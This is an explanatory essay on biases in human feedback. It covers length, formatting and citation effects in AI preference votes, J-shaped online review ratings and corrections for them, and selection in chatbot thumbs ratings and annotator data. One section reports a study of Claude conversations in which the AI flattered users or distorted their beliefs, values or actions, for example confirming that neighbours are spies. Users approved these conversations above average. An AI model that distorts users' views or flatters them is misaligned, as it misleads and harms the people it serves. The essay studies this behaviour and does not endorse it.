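On SEAL Showdown, answers that were 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while answers that much shorter won 20%. The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also rate both answers good or both bad. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, dropped from first place to fourth.

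Formatting was similarly associated with votes. Some models mark headings, lists and bold type in Markdown, a notation that the application turns into formatted text. OpenAI's o3 often sent plain text instead, and adjusting for Markdown moved it from ninth place to fifth. Neither adjustment shows that length or formatting caused the extra votes, since models that format their answers well may also be better in other ways.

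The advantage of length depends on the question. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes on AI models that search the web. They added the difference in length to a Bradley-Terry model and obtained a coefficient of 0.334. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the standardised scale would therefore win about 58% of the time. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was 0.156, which corresponds to 54%.

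In other data, length hardly seems to matter. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic had published from its work on helpful and harmless assistants. The preferred responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

A small average gap does not by itself mean that length had a weak effect. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by the same number of characters, and the longer one wins with probability p. Then

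average gap = (2p − 1) × difference in length

If the answers differ by 200 characters, a gap of 16 characters means the longer one wins 54% of the time. If they differ by only 50, the longer one wins 66% of the time, about the same as for much larger differences on SEAL Showdown. Oprea and Bâra found that most pairs differed little in length, so their averages could reflect either a weak preference for length or a stronger one whose effect was limited by the small differences.

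The 16-character gap may also be a larger share of each answer than it appears. The paper's examples are whole conversations that are identical up to the last reply. If the averages also cover whole conversations, the entire gap comes from the last replies. In a 250-character reply, 16 characters would be 6%, compared with less than 2% of the full 940. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model length as an extra input, it picked the preferred answer 75% of the time, up from 72%. A measure of toxicity helped more, raising the figure to 78%.

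Scientists' votes give equally mixed evidence about length. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions. In ResearchQA, an answer that was longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) was 21 percentage points more likely to win. In the much larger SciArena, length had no statistically significant effect. The ResearchQA figure comes from 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, and the analysis did not control for which model wrote each answer. If the better model also wrote longer answers, its advantage would have appeared as an effect of length.

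People sometimes prefer the shorter text. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a voting site where researchers compare anonymous AI outputs. Voters there generally favoured concise reviews of scientific papers over exhaustive ones. In one example, the longer review had more than 7,000 words, over four times as many as the shorter one. *OmniScientist* suggests that readers of exhaustive reviews may struggle to find the main judgement among the minor comments.

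### When is a preference for length a mistake?

Suppose someone asks how to contest a parking fine. One answer explains whom to write to, and the other also gives the deadline. The second answer is longer and better, so a voter who picks it has judged quality correctly. Choices like this may account for most of a correlation between length and votes.

The same correlation between length and votes can have different causes. For example, two crowds might each vote on 100 pairs of answers and pick the longer one 60 times. In the first crowd's pairs, the longer answer is better 60 times, and the voters always choose correctly. In the second crowd's pairs, the longer answer is better only 50 times. These voters choose correctly in 80 pairs but take the longer answer without reading in the other 20. If the longer answer is better in half of those 20 pairs, the second crowd makes ten errors, all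 in favour of length.

An independent check on which answer was better can distinguish careless voters from those biased towards length, which vote totals alone cannot do. It shows how many mistakes voters made and in which direction. Careless voters who choose at random will wrongly favour short answers about as often as long ones, while biased voters will mostly err in one direction. Hosking and colleagues used this approach to study the effect of confident-sounding answers, comparing crowdworkers' error reports with their own. It works best for questions whose answers an expert can verify.

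A second approach is to edit the answers. Researchers could write four replies about the parking fine: a short and a long one that include the deadline, and a short and a long one that omit it. The long versions would repeat points or add pleasantries but no facts. If voters prefer the long version whether or not it contains the deadline, they are rewarding length itself. Their preference for replies with the deadline measures the value of the information. Truly useless padding is difficult to write, since a repeated point may help a reader who missed it the first time.

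Researchers can also keep the words the same and change how people receive them, as compar:IA did by accident. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to read or listen to the same 100 pairs of answers and analysed ratings from 94 of them. Longer answers scored higher in both groups, but the same increase in length went with a rise of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale among readers and 3.5 among listeners. Extra useful content cannot fully explain the larger rise among readers, because both groups received the same content. The 3.5 points common to both groups could reflect content, length or both.

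Even the difference of 1.4 points is not clearly an error, since a long answer may be less useful to a listener, who can't skim it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to 3 points. The average reader and the average listener preferred the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs, hardly more than chance. Broukhim and colleagues also found that people in both groups gave higher scores to whichever answer came second. This is easier to call a mistake, because the researchers balanced the order and it had nothing to do with quality.

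Statistical adjustment is the easiest option and the least conclusive. Hou and colleagues used software to estimate how much of each answer's content was missing from the other answer, and adjusted for this when they calculated the effect of length. Their measure detects extra content but not whether that content is true or useful, so the length effect may still include some of the value of a good long answer.

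### Do people check citations or count them?

References are meant to help readers verify an answer, but readers can see that there are many without opening any. *OmniScientist* reports that AI-written literature reviews with more citations consistently did better on ScienceArena, and that a large difference in citation count was almost decisive. Reviews that discussed a few important works in depth often lost to reviews that cited more. The paper attributes this to a "visual bias", but it gives examples rather than vote counts. In one example, the losing review had only five citations, too few to survey a research field. Voters may have been judging coverage, which is part of what a literature review is for.

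Miroyan and colleagues covered a wider range of questions. The coefficient for the number of cited sources was 0.209, which means that an answer one unit ahead gets about 55% of the votes. They also used a language model to compare each citation in about 800 conversations with the claim it was meant to support. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. If people were checking references, the coefficient for irrelevant ones should have been much lower. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

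The values 0.29 and 0.27 are nearly equal, which suggests that voters respond more to the presence of references than to their content. But Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of both kinds, and people may like it for the claims rather than the citations.

Hou and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, because they separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety with a formula from information theory:

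variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations of four different papers give a variety of 2, and four citations of the same paper give 0. Citing each of the four papers twice doubles the number of citations but leaves the variety at 2. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its margin over its rival on one feature grows by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same.

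| Feature | SciArena (12,249 comparisons) | ResearchQA (169 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | not tested | −10.1 |

In both collections, people preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations in total. A citation mismatch occurs when the text cites a number that is missing from the reference list, or the list includes an entry that the text never cites. Penalising mismatches is sensible and easy, because a reader can notice them without opening any sources.

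Part of the disagreement between the studies could come from how they counted citations. An answer with more citations usually cites more different sources as well. In ResearchQA, an answer one standard deviation ahead in both number and variety of citations would gain about 11.7 − 6.5 = 5.2 points, so a study that counted citations without measuring variety would conclude that people like them. The same sum for SciArena is −1.7, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The voters differed too. SciArena and ResearchQA relied on researchers, who may be quicker to notice that an answer keeps citing the same paper, while Search Arena was open to the public.

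None of these studies showed human voters answers in which only the citations had been changed. Hou and colleagues ran that experiment on four LLM judges, using the ResearchQA answers. Scrambling the words in the titles of cited papers, or giving the papers wrong publication years, made the judges between 6 and 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses in the reference list, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not open the links, but people can, so showing human voters the same altered lists would reveal how often they do.

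## Why are product ratings J-shaped, and can the average be repaired?

Most people who could rate a product never do, and Amazon ratings suggest that those who do are not a random sample. *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (Hu, Zhang and Pavlou, 2009) found that 78% of book ratings, 73% of DVD ratings and 72% of video ratings from 2005 were four or five stars. A bar chart of these ratings is J-shaped.

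*Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007), an earlier and longer version of the work, covers individual products. Even products that averaged three stars had mostly high and low scores, so the average described an opinion that few reviewers held. Among products with at least 20 reviews, 90% had ratings that failed a statistical test for a single peak.

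### Missing critics and a missing middle

Hu and colleagues attribute the J shape to two biases. Acquisition bias raises the average because people who expect to dislike a product don't buy it and so don't review it. Under-reporting bias arises because buyers who loved or hated the product post reviews to "brag or moan", while those who found it acceptable rarely bother.

In their model, the value of a product to one person is its quality plus that person's taste for it. People buy if the value is at least as high as the price, and a buyer then posts a review only if

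value < lower threshold, or value > upper threshold

Acquisition bias always raises the average rating in this model. Under-reporting can move it either way, depending on how many buyers lie beyond each threshold. The model simplifies by assuming that buyers act as if they knew beforehand how much they would like the product. So even its one-star reviewers got something worth the price, which is hard to reconcile with real complaints.

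The J could also arise because people really do love or hate most products, or because they exaggerate when they rate. To test these ideas, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a music CD, "Mr. A-Z", and asked them all to listen to it and rate it on a website that resembled Amazon. Sixty of them did.

| | Students | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| Share giving five stars | 3% | almost half |
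| Share giving one star | 7% | 17% |
| Shape | single peak | J |

If the CD divided listeners into people who loved it and people who hated it, or if people generally exaggerated, the students' ratings should also have had two peaks. The students who felt more strongly said they would be more willing to post a review on Amazon, as under-reporting bias predicts.

The experiment used one CD and one group of students. Unlike Amazon's customers, the students hadn't chosen the CD, and nearly all of them rated it. The gap of 0.42 stars therefore combines both biases, along with any difference in taste between the two groups. A cleaner design would also collect ratings from nearly everyone who had bought the CD and compare them with the posted reviews to isolate under-reporting.

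Moderate buyers may also be silent because they intend to post a review but drop out sooner than buyers with strong opinions. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) consider this possibility in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* Suppose that each day 5% of the remaining buyers with strong opinions forget about reviewing, compared with 20% of the remaining moderate buyers. After ten days, 60% of the first group but only 11% of the second would still remember. The J would then become more pronounced over time, and an early reminder would reach moderate buyers whom a later one would miss.

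### The shape depends on how people choose what to review

The J shape of Amazon's ratings is common but not universal. Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive* summarises a study of more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms. The researchers measured polarity, which on a five-star scale is the share of ratings that are ones or fives. Polarity would be 40% if people used all five scores equally often. More than two-thirds of the platforms were above 40%, including Amazon and Airbnb, while RateBeer, MovieLens and Netflix were below 30%.

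Ratings tended to be less polarized on platforms where each member wrote many reviews, and this accounted for 39% of the variation in polarity. People who review almost everything they try also review the forgettable things. But the comparison covered only 25 platforms, which also differed in other ways, such as what they sell and how long their rating scales are. The researchers therefore compared frequent and infrequent reviewers of the same restaurants on Yelp. One- and five-star ratings made up 57% of the ratings from infrequent reviewers and 36% of those from frequent ones.

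They also ran an experiment in which some people reviewed the last product they had used and others picked which product to review. Those who had no choice gave fewer extreme ratings. This is better evidence that selective posting creates the two peaks than the CD experiment was, because everyone reviewed a product they had used. It doesn't explain why almost all the platforms, including those with low polarity, lean towards positive ratings. Acquisition bias could explain that, but so could most products being reasonably good.

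### Recovering the average of a hundred buyers

If a shop knew how likely each kind of buyer was to post, it could correct under-reporting bias exactly. Suppose 100 people buy a kettle and their chance of posting depends only on their opinion of it.

| Opinion | Buyers | Chance of posting | Expected reviews | Weight per review | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 5 | 40% | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
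| 2 stars | 10 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 stars | 25 | 4% | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 stars | 35 | 10% | 3.5 | 10 | 35 |
| 5 stars | 25 | 40% | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |

The average opinion of all 100 buyers is 3.65. The 17.5 expected reviews average 4.06 and form a J, although the buyers' opinions have a single peak at four stars. Delighted and furious buyers are equally likely to post in this example, but the average rises because there are five times as many delighted buyers.

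The remedy, inverse-probability weighting, counts each review as 1 divided by its chance of appearing:

corrected average = Σ (rating / chance of posting) / Σ (1 / chance of posting)

A three-star buyer has a 4% chance of posting, so each three-star review counts as 25 buyers. The last column of the table then matches the second, and the average returns to 3.65. Only the relative chances matter. If every buyer were half as likely to post, all the weights would double and the average would stay the same.

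The correction is fragile with so few reviews. If two three-star buyers happened to post instead of one, the corrected average would be 3.52, and if none did, it would be 3.87. More sales would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't tell the shop which weights to use. The shop can count its silent buyers, but it doesn't know what they thought. It would expect exactly the same reviews if every buyer had a 17.5% chance of posting and opinions really were J-shaped, in which case the true average would be 4.06 and the correction would introduce an error. (AI developers have the same problem with users who press neither thumb.)

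Acquisition bias is even harder to correct. If another 100 people had considered the kettle and decided against it, and would have given it 2.55 stars on average, the average over all 200 people would be 3.10. Weighting the existing reviews can't recover that average, because people who never bought the kettle have no chance of posting a review. To get their ratings, the shop would have to give kettles to people who didn't want them, much as the researchers did with the CD.

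Whether it should try depends on who will use the rating. Someone already inclined to buy this type of kettle may care only about the opinions of similar people, so 3.65 is the right target for her, while someone choosing a present for a stranger may want 3.10. Hu and colleagues include a product's price and the spread and two peaks of its ratings in their correction. They show that the corrected rating predicts future sales better than the plain average. But sales depend on what shoppers believe, so this is weak evidence that the correction brings the rating closer to the product's quality.

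### What happens when a seller asks for reviews?

A hotel group provided a rare chance to measure the posting probabilities. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had the private survey scores of 389,789 guests and could see which of them also posted a public review. The group invited about a quarter of them, chosen at random, to post a review as soon as they finished the survey. Her estimates imply roughly these chances of posting:

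| Private score out of 10 | Not invited | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

The angriest guests were more than six times as likely to post as those who gave a 7 when neither group was invited, and 1.6 times as likely when both were. Karaman measured the mismatch between private scores and those of the guests who posted with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Invitations reduced it from 0.078 to 0.016.

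Inviting guests to write reviews hardly changed the average. For a typical hotel, guests' private scores were equivalent to 4.41 stars. Karaman calculated that the public average would be 4.51 if the hotel invited everyone and 4.49 if it invited nobody, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without invitations, a surplus of angry reviews offsets part of the surplus of delighted ones. Invitations reduce both, so the distribution improves but the error in the average remains. Inviting guests would therefore help a site that shows the full spread of ratings, but would add very little accuracy if the site shows only the average.

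Even the private scores aren't the opinions of all guests. Only about 2% of the people who received the survey answered it, and the analysis covers only members of the group's loyalty programme. The experiment shows how survey respondents become reviewers, but it doesn't show how those respondents differ from other guests. The group also had little need for inverse-probability weights, since it could average the private scores directly. The weights would be useful if they also worked at hotels that don't run surveys, but Karaman did not test this.

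Invitations also affected other sites. The hotel group tried them for a week at randomly chosen hotels before introducing them everywhere. Over the following months, the American hotels in the trial received about 48% fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor than expected without the invitations. Karaman suggests that angry guests want to complain only once, and that the hotel's own site had already let them do so. An invitation can therefore make the reviews on one site more representative while reducing the number of critical reviews on another.

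Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse (2017) proposed a similar remedy for shops in *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems*. The shop emails a random sample of buyers to ask for reviews, and hides existing reviews while they write so that they can't copy them. Sterner (2026) reports in a survey of the research, *Biases in online reputation systems*, that reviews collected this way were more positive than unprompted ones. This shows that invitations change the result, but not that they make it more accurate, because the comparison doesn't measure what all buyers thought.

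Random invitations also stop helping if the people who accept them are unusual. Bayerl et al. (2025), in *The weekend effect in online reviews*, found that invitations sent at weekends brought in more negative reviews than those sent on weekdays, mainly because different people respond at weekends. Two shops with equally satisfied customers could therefore get different averages just by emailing invitations on different days. Karaman also notes that some hotels using TripAdvisor's invitation service had asked only the guests they expected to be pleased, which would make the selection bias worse.

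Paying for reviews brings in people whom an email alone would not persuade. Sterner describes an experiment by Fradkin and Holtz in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing a property that had no reviews yet. The coupon produced more reviews, and they were more negative than unpaid ones, but sales did not change. Fradkin and Holtz concluded that the paid reviews conveyed less information about the quality of a stay, so the coupon did not simply add the ratings missing from an otherwise good sample. The lower ratings might still be closer to the truth if unpaid reviews are too positive, as they were at Karaman's hotels.

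Airbnb's coupon did not depend on what the guest wrote. A rebate from the seller gives the buyer a reason to rate generously, and Sterner discusses such rebates alongside fake reviews as ways for sellers to influence their reputations. A shop that wants to pay for missing reviews should therefore pay the same amount for any rating and keep the seller out of the payment.

### Can a formula replace the missing reviews?

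The simplest correction a shop can make without contacting anyone is trimming, which means dropping the one-star and five-star ratings because there are too many of them. In the kettle example, this leaves an average of 3.45, which is closer to the true 3.65 than the posted 4.06. But the improvement is luck, because 30 of the 100 buyers really did hold extreme opinions and trimming ignores them all. A trimmed average can never be above 4 or below 2, so it would be badly wrong for a kettle that nearly everyone loves or hates.

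Ocean (2023), in *Weighting ratings*, ran two experiments in which people judged the quality of ten products and services from their ratings. Removing extreme ratings while keeping the average the same made no difference to their judgments overall, and neither did flagging suspicious ratings or warning people about manipulation. Participants mostly relied on the average. They treated three, four and five stars as similarly positive and reacted strongly to one-star ratings. The experiments tested how people read ratings, so a trimmed average could still be more accurate than the original. But the results suggest that a shop can't rely on readers to correct the average themselves.

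A shop could keep every review but give some reviewers more weight. Columbia Business School recommends favouring people who review often, since they are less likely to report only their best and worst experiences. But Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025) point out that experienced reviewers have higher standards and judge high-quality products more strictly. Suppose a good kettle averages 4.0 stars from frequent reviewers and 4.6 from an equal number of occasional reviewers, or 4.3 overall. A mediocre kettle reviewed only by occasional reviewers also averages 4.3. Counting frequent reviewers twice lowers the good kettle to 4.2, below the mediocre one. Bondi and colleagues recommend adjusting for each reviewer's strictness, which a shop would need to do before giving frequent reviewers more weight.

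Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, take a more cautious approach. They assume that the shop knows only a minimum, q, for the posting probabilities, rather than each probability itself. They calculate the lowest and highest true averages that could have produced the posted reviews, and choose the midpoint. With very many reviews, no other method has a smaller worst-case error.

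For the kettle, q is 4%. The lowest average arises if buyers with a one-star opinion posted 4% of the time and everyone else always posted. The two one-star reviews then stand for 50 buyers, the other 15.5 reviews stand only for themselves, and the average is 1.82. The highest average, 4.94, arises if five-star buyers were the reluctant ones. The midpoint is 3.38, which is 0.27 below the truth, whereas the plain average is 0.41 above it. The range is more informative than the midpoint, since it shows that the reviews rule out almost nothing when posting probabilities could be as low as 4%. (A shop that knows it sold only 100 kettles could narrow the range, because the highest average requires more than 250 buyers.)

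Guo and colleagues used Karaman's data on invited guests to test the midpoint method and a second method that also uses the number of people who stayed silent. They converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 7 and set q at 30%.

| | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All surveyed guests | 5.53 | none |
| Posted reviews, plain average | 5.75 | 0.22 |
| Midpoint method | 5.66 | 0.13 |
| Method using the number of silent guests | 6.03 | 0.50 |

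The midpoint method removed about 40% of the error. The other method more than doubled the error, despite using more information. It estimates the silent guests' average by mixing only the lowest and highest possible scores. Because far more people had posted sevens than ones, its estimate was about 6.3, while the actual average was about 5.3. Under-reporting bias means that silent people tend to have moderate opinions, so a method that assigns them extreme ones can easily fail on ordinary hotels, even if it protects against the worst case.

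This test was also favourable because nearly half of these guests had posted, which made a minimum of 30% reasonable. Among guests who received no invitation, fewer than 1% of those who gave a 7 posted, so the range of possible averages would have been much wider.

### Does asking for the star first make ratings more extreme?

All these corrections assume that the posted scores are sound and that the problem lies in who posted them. But the review form itself may help to create the J. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, asked people to recall a restaurant meal that had left them satisfied or dissatisfied. Half gave a star rating and then wrote at least 30 words about the meal, while the other half wrote first. In the first experiment, with 219 participants, the average ratings were:

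| | Stars first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying meal | 4.86 | 4.21 |
| Dissatisfying meal | 1.87 | 2.24 |

Asking for the star rating before the written review widened the gap between ratings of good and bad meals from about two stars to three. In a second experiment, with 232 people, the effect was smaller but in the same direction. Participants who rated first reported relying more on their feelings, and Wang and colleagues argue that writing makes people recall details that moderate their first reaction. Selective posting can't explain the result, because the researchers decided at random who would write first and asked everyone for a rating.

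The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.92 for the group that averaged 4.86, but on a scale that ends at 5, a group of that size with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 0.74. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong. The second experiment makes the direction of the effect more believable, but an independent replication would be more useful than a precise reading of the table.

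Wang and colleagues also compared about 7.7 million reviews from Yelp, where reviewers choose a star rating before writing, and Letterboxd, a film site where they say reviewers write first. Yelp's ratings had two peaks, while Letterboxd's were more concentrated. The comparison adds little evidence that the order matters, because the sites cover different things and attract people with different reviewing habits. Those habits can change the shape of ratings even on a single site.

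More moderate ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who had a dreadful meal may be right to give it one star at once, and might raise that to an undeserved two after half an hour of careful writing. The experiments had no independent measure of the meals, so they can't show which order is better. Asking for text first could also put off buyers who have little to say, and these are often the moderate buyers whose ratings are already scarce. The people in the experiments had signed up to complete the task, so a shop would need to test both forms on its own customers and count how many abandon each.

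## Who rates AI answers, and do they speak for everyone?

Chatbot companies also get feedback from an unrepresentative group, because many conversations end without a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The users who do rate an answer choose to, like hotel guests who post a review without being asked. Paid annotators, by contrast, must judge each answer they are given, even if they have no opinion about it.

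### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The share of ratings that were thumbs up was 75.7% in October 2024, 72.8% in December 2024 and 83.7% in October 2025. The researchers call these raters self-selected and warn that the sample probably contains too many very helpful and very unhelpful conversations.

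The rise in approval may not mean users became happier. As models improve, people have fewer basic failures to complain about, and the share of rated conversations that were about software fell over the same period.

Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Examples include confirming that the neighbours are spies, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing a breakup message for the user to send word for word. The table compares approval of the flagged conversations with the 79.8% average for the whole sample. The frequencies come from a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, which Anthropic describes in its summary of the study.

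| What the AI could distort | Severe cases in ordinary use | Approval when the risk was moderate or severe | Approval when the distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | above average | above average |
| Values | 1 in 2,100 | above average | below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | above average | below average |

The low approval in the last column is partly due to how the researchers identified these cases. Signs of a distorted action or value often included regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. Signs of a distorted belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", and those users stayed pleased. Many others may have regretted a message the next day without returning to say so.

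Self-selection could also explain some of the high approval. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 users are satisfied, both in flagged conversations and in ordinary ones. If 2% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users rate ordinary conversations, those conversations get 14 thumbs up and 6 down, for 70% approval. If flattery makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate, the flagged conversations get 28 up and 6 down, or 82% approval, even though the same share of users is satisfied.

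Sharma and colleagues also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They found the same pattern in every subject area, so a different mix of topics is an unlikely explanation. In another test, they wrote 360 prompts designed to draw distorting answers from a model, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model to pick the best. The result was less worrying, because picking from more candidates barely changed the share of distorting answers. If people strongly preferred such answers, the reward model might have picked them more often, unless its training in honesty and harmlessness had offset the preference.

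### Are silent users less satisfied?

The thumbs data isn't enough to answer this question because it includes only users who gave ratings. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to estimate the missing ratings at a consumer-goods firm whose customers had rated only 537 of 8,880 support conversations, or 6%. Some customers had talked to an automated assistant and others to a person on the phone. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, read every transcript and estimated the customer's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

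| Judge's average score | Rated conversations | Unrated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 3.62 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the agent or assistant | 4.00 | 3.42 |
| Customer's effort (higher is worse) | 2.43 | 3.00 |

These figures put the average for all conversations at about 2.95, so the volunteers' conversations overstate satisfaction by about two-thirds of a point. (The paper gives 2.91 for both the unrated conversations and the full set, which can't be right if the rated ones scored higher.)

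Satisfied customers seem to have left ratings more often than frustrated ones, perhaps because the frustrated ones gave up before anyone asked them. According to the judge, the customer's mood worsened or stayed negative in 42% of conversations, and improved or stayed positive in 27%. If both groups had been equally likely to leave a rating, the rated conversations should have leaned negative, but they didn't. This pattern differs from the one behind a J-shaped distribution, in which both delighted and furious people post.

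Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, a vendor whose platform produced the scores. They could check the judge only on conversations that customers had rated, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the customers' scores and were right on average. They are confident about the direction of the gap but not its size, because they had few unhappy conversations to test the judge on.

The gap could be too large because the judge sometimes underestimates customers' satisfaction. In 83 of the rated chats, its estimate differed from the customer's score by at least two points. The most common reason, in 29 of them, was that the judge marked down an unresolved problem while the customer was happy to have been heard or passed to someone who could help. For example, a customer with a missing parcel gave five stars where the judge predicted two. If unrated conversations end with such a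 handover more often, the judge has underestimated those customers' satisfaction. In 23 chats, the judge made the opposite mistake and scored a polished conversation too highly even though it never completed the customer's task. The comparison also pools phone calls and chats, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two services.

At another company, the feedback users volunteered appears to have been much too negative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites an AI system whose quality was 34% as implied by raw feedback and an estimated 83% after correction. If both figures are shares of satisfactory answers, dissatisfied users must have been more than nine times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones. According to the paper, people give feedback far more often because something broke than because something delighted them.

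AI feedback has a counterpart to under-reporting bias, but its direction varies. A support firm may hear mostly from customers who were satisfied with the outcome, while a company with a feedback button may hear mostly from people who got a wrong answer. Because the bias can run either way, developers can't correct for it by lowering every approval rate by a standard amount.

### What two buttons leave out

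Thumbs ratings can't show a J-shaped distribution because they have no middle options for people to avoid. Suppose users rate two chatbots with stars. The first gets 75% fives and 25% ones, for an average of 4.0. The second gets 75% fours and 25% twos, for an average of 3.5. If users instead press thumbs up for four or five stars and thumbs down for one or two, both chatbots show 75% approval, even though the first divides its users sharply and the second draws milder reactions.

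Users with mild opinions who don't rate answers may or may not distort the approval rate. Suppose 30 delighted users press thumbs up, 10 furious users press thumbs down, and 60 users with mild opinions press neither. The measured approval rate is 75%. If 45 of the 60 are mildly pleased, approval among all 100 users is also 75%. If only 30 of them are, the true rate is 60%. The developer sees 30 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down in both cases.

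Adding a neutral button would capture some moderate opinions, but only from people willing to press it. Someone who leaves no rating may have a mild opinion, be in a hurry or never have noticed the buttons. If 2% of conversations receive a rating and 75% of those are thumbs up, the share that would be thumbs up if every conversation were rated could be anywhere from 1.5% to 99.5%. Narrowing that range requires information about the people who didn't rate.

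### Annotators who have to answer

A developer who pays annotators can choose which answers they judge, so there is no silent majority to worry about. But an annotator who has no opinion must still give an answer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether annotators' answers reflect preferences at all, compares this with a problem in opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call these responses non-attitudes, because the person had no stable opinion to report.

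In the PRISM feedback data, one person scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The user had typed "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 of them (57%) were non-attitudes. The researchers had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so that percentage doesn't apply to all annotations.

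In another 14 cases, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another. Such scores contain some information about what the person values, whereas the scores for "Hello" probably contain none.

Allowing ties doesn't fully solve this, because a tie doesn't show whether an annotator found two answers equally good after careful thought or couldn't follow either one. A "cannot judge" button separates these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend counting how often people use it, since heavy use may mean the instructions are unclear.

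Paid annotators can also share a bias that hiring more of the same kind would not remove. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' choices in the same direction. There is more evidence that background matters. The paper cites Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Paying everyone for an answer does not fix this if the developer hires from a narrow group.

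### Does filtering remove errors or opinions?

One response to unreliable annotators is to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect on PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to fulfil various requests. They ranked annotators by inconsistency, repeatedly drew panels of five, and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

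The paper's appendix makes the 18.6% figure harder to interpret. It lists 17 labels that changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 that changed when they came only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% counts only the 17 changes, there were about 91 requests. If it counts both sets of changes, there were about 150, and removing the less consistent half changed only 11% of the labels. Some labels would also change by chance when half the annotators are removed, and removing a random half would show how many.

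A more serious problem is that the measure of inconsistency doesn't compare answers to the same question. It compares an annotator's scores for different requests on one theme, such as weapons or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that annotator's scores

A value near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. The two invented annotators below scored the same five requests about weapons.

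| | Scores | Average | Variance | Expected variance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 80, 80, 85, 90, 90 | 85 | 25 | 800 | 0.03 |
| Annotator B | 10, 10, 50, 90, 90 | 50 | 1,600 | 800 | 2 |

By this measure, B is very inconsistent. But if two of the requests were about military history and two asked for bomb-making instructions, B was paying closer attention than A. Filtering out B would also make the requests look more harmful. In the real data, the more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent ratings tend to err towards leniency. It could also mean that the measure penalises people who think only some requests on a sensitive theme are dangerous.

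The filter doesn't obviously exclude one demographic group. Age, education, politics, race and sex explained little of why some annotators were more inconsistent than others, although the researchers couldn't rule out small effects with data from only 97 annotators. But people can hold a minority opinion without belonging to a demographic minority, and a filter that favours strict annotators could exclude lenient ones of every background.

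Asking annotators the same question twice is a fairer way to filter them than checking whether they agree with the majority. Someone who always prefers blunt answers will pass even if 90% of annotators disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that every annotator has 15 to 20 repeats. They estimate this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project.

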